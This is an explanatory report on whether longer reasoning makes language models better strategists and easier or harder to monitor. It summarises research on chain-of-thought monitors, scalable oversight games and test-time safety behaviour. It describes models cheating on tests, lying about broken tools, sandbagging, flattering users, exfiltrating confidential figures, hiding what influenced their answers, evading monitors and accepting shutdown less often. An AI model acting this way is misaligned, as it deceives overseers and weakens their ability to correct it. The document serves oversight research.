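### Whether longer thinking makes better strategists

Longer thinking probably makes language models somewhat better at games with hidden information, and it makes at least one model a quicker negotiator. The direct evidence is thin: small gains in four model families, only one of them statistically significant on its own, and one bargaining experiment in which both sides thought equally long. None of it suggests that strategic skills gain more than mathematics or programming. The specialised programs show that much larger gains are possible, but they had search methods built for hidden information and, in most cases, extensive preparation.

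The results fit the feedback view reasonably well. A negotiator learns little during a deal about what the other side would have accepted, and extra effort did not clearly change who got the better terms. The view also predicts larger gains in poker if a model can simulate many hands while it plays. Researchers could test this by giving a model a program that deals possible hands but does not recommend actions, and varying the model's thinking time.

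The attackers' view has not been tested in an experiment where the two sides think for different lengths of time. GPT-5.2 at high effort could negotiate against GPT-5.2 at low effort, with each taking both roles. Given the variation in Liang and Xu's results, about 430 negotiations in each condition would be enough to detect a 5-point shift in the share of profit. In half of the negotiations, the low-effort side could be shown the other side's reasoning. If the advantage comes from private planning, most of it should disappear in that half.

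The same setting could provide a matching task without an opponent, in which the model is given the production cost, the resale price and the demand forecast and works out the most profitable order quantity. Researchers could adjust the difficulty until the model, at low effort, answered correctly about as often as it got more than half of the profit when negotiating. They could then compare how much high effort changed the odds of each.

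## Oversight of AI systems by other AI systems

Unlike a poker player, an AI model working for a company usually can't keep its reasoning private, because a monitor can read everything it writes and does. Longer reasoning might help the model misbehave without getting caught, but it also gives the monitor more evidence, which the monitor can spend longer analyzing.

### Three ways to test a monitor

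Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study that OpenAI published in December 2025, measured how well a monitor can predict what a model did. To score a monitor, researchers need to know the right answer themselves, and sometimes that means knowing why a model acted as it did. Guan and colleagues used three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, they change the prompt and see whether the model's answer changes. For example, they add a patient's own guess at the diagnosis to a medical case. If the guess sways the model, the monitor should find signs of this in the chain of thought.
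- In a process test, the model solves a mathematics or physics problem for which experts have listed the possible routes to the answer. If the model gets the right answer, the monitor should be able to identify one of those routes.
- In an outcome-property test, the result itself reveals what the model did. A model that passes the tests for an impossible programming task must have cheated, and the monitor should notice.

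The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and wrongly flags 10% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flipping a coin scores 0.25. Unlike accuracy, this score does not depend on how often the model misbehaves. If a model cheats 1% of the time, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate but scores zero.

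Intervention tests must correct for answers that match a hint by chance. Suppose a model follows a hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options. It gives the hinted answer 85% of the time with the hint, and would give it 25% of the time if it only guessed. The hint must therefore account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the matching answers. A monitor receives the full score if it flags at least that share.

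### Longer chains of thought

Guan and colleagues ran each of several OpenAI models at different levels of reasoning effort and kept the monitor the same. Models were generally easier to monitor when their chains of thought were longer. A monitor given only the chain of thought did much better than one given only the model's actions and final answer, and a monitor given everything usually did best. Monitors often missed what they were meant to detect when the chain of thought was short or when they were given only actions.

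This supports the defenders' argument about readable reasoning, but there were exceptions. In one test, the model's tools were broken and it could either admit this or pretend to have finished the task. Lying takes no planning here, and in some cases the chain of thought contained no sign of the lie. Monitors were also bad at detecting when a model had changed its judgement of a personal dispute to agree with the user.

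OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the study, reports that reasoning models also became better monitors at higher effort, including weak models watching a stronger one. When watching o4-mini, monitors gained more from extra thinking if they could read its chain of thought than if they saw only its actions. This resembles the results on factual questions, where longer thinking could not supply information that a model lacked.

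Under the feedback view, monitors should gain little unless they learn which cases they missed. These monitors improved without that feedback, which is some evidence against the view. However, OpenAI's score uses a different scale from the hacking and mathematics curves, so the sizes of the gains can't be compared.

### The price of a more readable model

OpenAI also trained a family of models of different sizes, using up to about a hundred times as much compute for the largest as for the smallest. A small model thinking for longer could match the capability of a large model at low effort, and when it did, it was easier to monitor.

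This takes more compute and usually more time. If the developer instead spent the extra compute on letting the large model think longer, that model would perform slightly better but be harder to monitor. OpenAI calls this sacrifice a "monitorability tax". The size of the tax is uncertain, because OpenAI trained only one model of each size and measured ability only in mathematics, science and programming.

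A monitor can also read the chain of thought a model produces when asked a follow-up question, such as whether it used the hint. This improved monitoring most when the original reasoning was short, and asking repeatedly helped further. The new reasoning was more informative than the model's answers. A company could ask follow-up questions only in suspicious cases, which would take less compute than having the model think longer every time.

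Training did not seem to undo these benefits. Over two large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early and then stayed mostly steady, apart from a dip in the middle of one run. It also appeared to collapse late in a run on one test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced that drop to a statistical error. The model had almost stopped sandbagging, and the old method counted ordinary mistakes as sandbagging that the monitor had missed. The new method uses some of the model's answers to select questions where the intervention has a clear effect and the rest to calculate the score.

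The study used only OpenAI models as monitors, which may have made OpenAI's models look easier to read than other companies' models. It also mostly tested models that had no particular reason to hide their reasoning. Under those conditions, monitoring improved when either the monitored model or the monitor reasoned for longer. If the monitored model could disguise its reasoning, its longer reasoning might instead make monitoring worse.

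### Control over the chain of thought

A model has to control what it writes while it thinks in order to disguise its reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, tested this ability with more than 13,000 tasks. Each paired an ordinary problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words.

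The 13 models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Their reasoning often included statements that they were breaking it, but they continued to do so. Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control than smaller ones, and telling models that someone was monitoring them raised it slightly. Control fell when the models reasoned for longer, and it fell by more than a factor of ten in one small model during reinforcement learning.

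If this also held for models trying to hide something, longer reasoning would make hiding harder. But writing in lowercase is very different from concealing a plan, so the test is at best an early warning. OpenAI chose this test because it is hard to recreate all the conditions that might lead a model to evade a monitor.

The warning came within six months, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported far more control in the new model. The comparison below covers only chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

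| Model | Share of chains of thought that obeyed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

When told to think about anything except the question, Astra filled its chain of thought with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. Astra's control over its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models. OpenAI does not know why, but is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise what Astra wrote there.

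Longer chains of thought are still harder to control, all else being equal. If Astra were equally likely to break a rule in every stretch of 100 tokens, a 60.9% success rate over 1,000 tokens would mean that it followed the rule in 95% of stretches. Its success rate over 10,000 tokens would then be only 0.7%. The actual drop is probably less steep, because Astra can sometimes follow a complicated rule throughout a very long chain of thought. A model that has fully mastered a rule may almost never break it.

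### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

Astra was also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because it wrote less. At medium effort, its chains of thought were much shorter than Sol's and more often nearly empty, so they left out evidence the monitor needed.

The gap narrowed as the chains of thought got longer. It almost closed on some tests but remained on two, one involving destructive actions and the other a patient's opinion of their own diagnosis. On both, the added information changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. A longer chain of thought does not help a monitor much if it omits what actually influenced the answer.

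Astra's actions were easier to interpret than Sol's when the monitor saw only actions. In one test, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, and Astra did better on monitorability only because it hid them less cleverly. A monitor that saw both actions and reasoning generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

These results are consistent with the finding that a given model becomes easier to monitor as it thinks longer. They show that a newer model may need less written reasoning for the same task, which can remove that benefit. UK AISI's tests suggest that, without any chain of thought, Astra may be able to complete tasks about ten times as long as earlier models can.

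Astra sometimes evaded monitors when OpenAI instructed it to, though apparently not on tasks that required it to reason in writing. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

Researchers are now trying to train models to be easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that this is possible, and *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tests three training methods on three open-weight models with up to 24 billion parameters. However, rewarding a model for reasoning that looks honest may teach it to write a misleading account.

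### Overseers and adversaries of unequal ability

A company may want to use an older model that it trusts to watch a stronger one that it doesn't. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the overseer's chances change as both models become more capable. They had language models play four games and gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as an overseer and one as an adversary. If these ratings are G for the overseer and H for the adversary, the overseer wins with probability

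1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400)).

An overseer that is 400 points behind therefore wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. They expected the rating in each game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model played as well as possible. Ratings in a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. In the four oversight games, they focused mostly on the slopes of the rising parts.

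| Game | What the adversary does | What the overseer does | How ratings change with general ability | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Secretly eliminates other players | Tries to identify the killer in group discussion | Both rise, the overseer's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argues for an assigned answer | Judges which debater is right | The overseer's rises, the adversary's stays flat | 51.7% |
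| Backdoor Code | Hides a harmful change in a program | Checks the program for hidden behaviour | The adversary's rises steeply, the overseer's hardly at all | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Plays an AI trying to escape from a company | Tries to stop the escape | The overseer's rises, the adversary's stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

The 51.7% for Debate is only slightly above the 50% that a judge would get by picking a side at random. In Wargames, the overseer's success rate is low despite a favourable slope. Because the adversary's rating hardly depends on its general ability, the overseer would also usually lose to an adversary no more capable than itself.

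Backdoor Code found that more capable models were more likely to write a hidden change that worked, but the overseer was just as likely to spot a working change when a more capable model wrote it. The adversaries' gain therefore came from ordinary programming skill rather than better deception, even though the paper seems to support the attackers' view most clearly.

### Oversight in several steps

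The success rates in the table assume that oversight can happen in stages. A trusted model oversees one that is slightly more capable. If that succeeds, the second model becomes trusted and oversees a third. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each stage.

Suppose each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role, and overseers have a 400-point advantage over equally capable adversaries. For a target 400 points more capable than the first overseer, the chances are:

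| Number of stages | Overseer's advantage at each stage | Success at each stage | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 points | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 300 points | 85% | 52% |

Two stages work better than one, but with four, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of easier contests. If overseers had no advantage at equal ability, a single stage would be best, but it would succeed only 9% of the time.

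This study compared different models without varying how long each one thinks. If longer thinking added the same number of points to both sides' general ability, the slopes would favour the overseer in Mafia, Debate and Wargames and the adversary in Backdoor Code. But longer thinking improves some skills much more than others, so it may not act like a general increase in ability. The models were also told to play their roles, and most are now several generations old.

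### How longer reasoning can make answers worse

Besides affecting whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour, longer reasoning could change how often a model misbehaves, either because the model makes more mistakes or because it forms different intentions.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which reasoning models do worse when they think for longer. They tested nine models in two main ways. In the first, they told a model to use a set number of thinking tokens, from zero to 16,384 for some models. In the second, they let the model decide how long to think, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter attempts with the longer ones.

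One type of trivial question mentioned an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. When Claude Opus 4 was told to think longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% with the probabilities, and to about 80% with the code. Its reasoning kept returning to the extra information as if it had to be used. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was stable with the probabilities and improved with the code.

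o3 had trouble when an easy question resembled a famous puzzle. One question gave the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models recognised the birthday paradox and tried to apply its complicated solution. o3 did better when irrelevant text made the puzzle harder to recognise.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from information about their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, but with longer thinking several models gave more weight to sleep and stress, which seem plausible but predict grades poorly. Showing the models examples of other students with their grades largely fixed the problem. This is consistent with the feedback view, since the examples gave the models something to check their ideas against.

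When models chose how long to think about logic puzzles, all nine were less accurate in their longer attempts, which often contained a lot of second-guessing. But several became more accurate when Gema and colleagues told them to think longer. Models may therefore think for longer partly because they are already stuck. These tasks were also designed to mislead, and longer thinking made little difference on standard school arithmetic.

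### Whether longer reasoning changes what models want to do

Gema and colleagues then gave the models 15 sets of multiple-choice questions related to safety. The topics included accepting changes to their goals, seeking power or wealth, cooperating with other AI systems and being shut down.

The clearest change was in Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 953 questions about being shut down. The share of answers accepting shutdown fell from 60% without reasoning to 47% with the most reasoning. For o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed at about 71% or 72%. With this many questions, the margin of error on each change is at most about 4 points, so Sonnet 4's drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, but o3's rise could be.

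Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference about its survival. With more reasoning, it often expressed reluctance to stop helping people, while questioning whether this feeling was real. This change in what the model writes about itself may not affect what it would do if someone tried to shut it down.

Most of the other safety tests showed flat or noisy results. Several models were less willing to accept some changes to their goals with a little reasoning than with none, but further reasoning had little effect. OpenAI's o3-mini did worse with more reasoning on a test of preferring short-term rewards. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't seem to push models in general towards dangerous goals, though it can change how some models respond on certain subjects.

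Longer reasoning sometimes improves behaviour. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tested how an instruction to pursue profit affects a model's judgement. The instruction made o4-mini about 20 percentage points more likely to make a permissive decision at low and default effort, but only 3 points more likely at high effort. The experiment had only ten trials in each condition. Models that resisted the instruction at one level of effort also resisted it at the others.

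A model's intentions may be harder to test when it thinks for longer. Apollo Research found that, at its second-highest effort setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples. At the highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. A longer chain of thought has more room for such remarks, so the increase may not mean that Astra was more suspicious. But if Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave outside tests.

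Longer runs can also lead to more misbehaviour even if the model's goals stay the same. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused internal access to one such model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed.

### The cost of false alarms

Most of the transcripts a monitor checks are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of a million harmless transcripts, people would need about 833 hours to review the 10,000 false alarms at five minutes each.

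Suppose a monitor flags 90 of 100 harmful transcripts, along with 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the 10,090 flagged transcripts are harmful, so reviewers have to read about 112 to find each real case, and may well start to skim.

For half of its flags to be correct, the monitor could raise only 90 false alarms. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall about 111-fold, from 1% to 0.009%, without the monitor missing more harmful transcripts. OpenAI's score would rise only from 0.891 to 0.900. A monitor can therefore score well and still raise too many false alarms to be practical for a large service.

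How much extra thinking this would take depends on how quickly it reduces false alarms. The rates in this table are invented.

| Effect of ten times as much thinking by the monitor | Extra thinking needed for a 111-fold reduction |
|---|---|
| False alarms fall by half | About 6 million times as much |
| False alarms fall to a fifth | About 850 times as much |
| False alarms fall to a tenth | About 111 times as much |

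As with suspected jailbreaks, a company can avoid much of this cost by having the monitor think longer only about transcripts that a quick check has flagged. Suppose this second check costs ten cents per transcript, clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real cases. Checking only the flagged transcripts would cost about $1,000, compared with $100,000 for every transcript. Reviewers would then need less than 16 hours to go through the remaining 100 false alarms and about 86 real cases.

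Having a model review a transcript again with more reasoning works only if the second review doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. A harmless transcript that looks suspicious at first may still look suspicious to the same model after more thought.

The number of flags depends heavily on how serious a problem has to be before anyone reviews it. When OpenAI had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 internal coding tasks in a simulation, its monitor flagged 34 of them for serious misbehaviour and 13.62% for minor problems. At those rates, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags and 136,000 minor ones. Many of the flags may have been correct, so these figures are not false-alarm rates.

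Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI's monitor for these agents sends suspicious cases to people for review. Guan and colleagues wrote that false alarms had not been a big obstacle there, but public services handle far more traffic. OpenAI now monitors all public use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

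Withers's point about concentrating compute applies here too. A model that misbehaves needs to reason at length only in the few transcripts where it misbehaves, while the monitor has to check them all. If every monitored model wrote ten times as much, the monitor would have ten times as much to read, even before doing any extra reasoning of its own.
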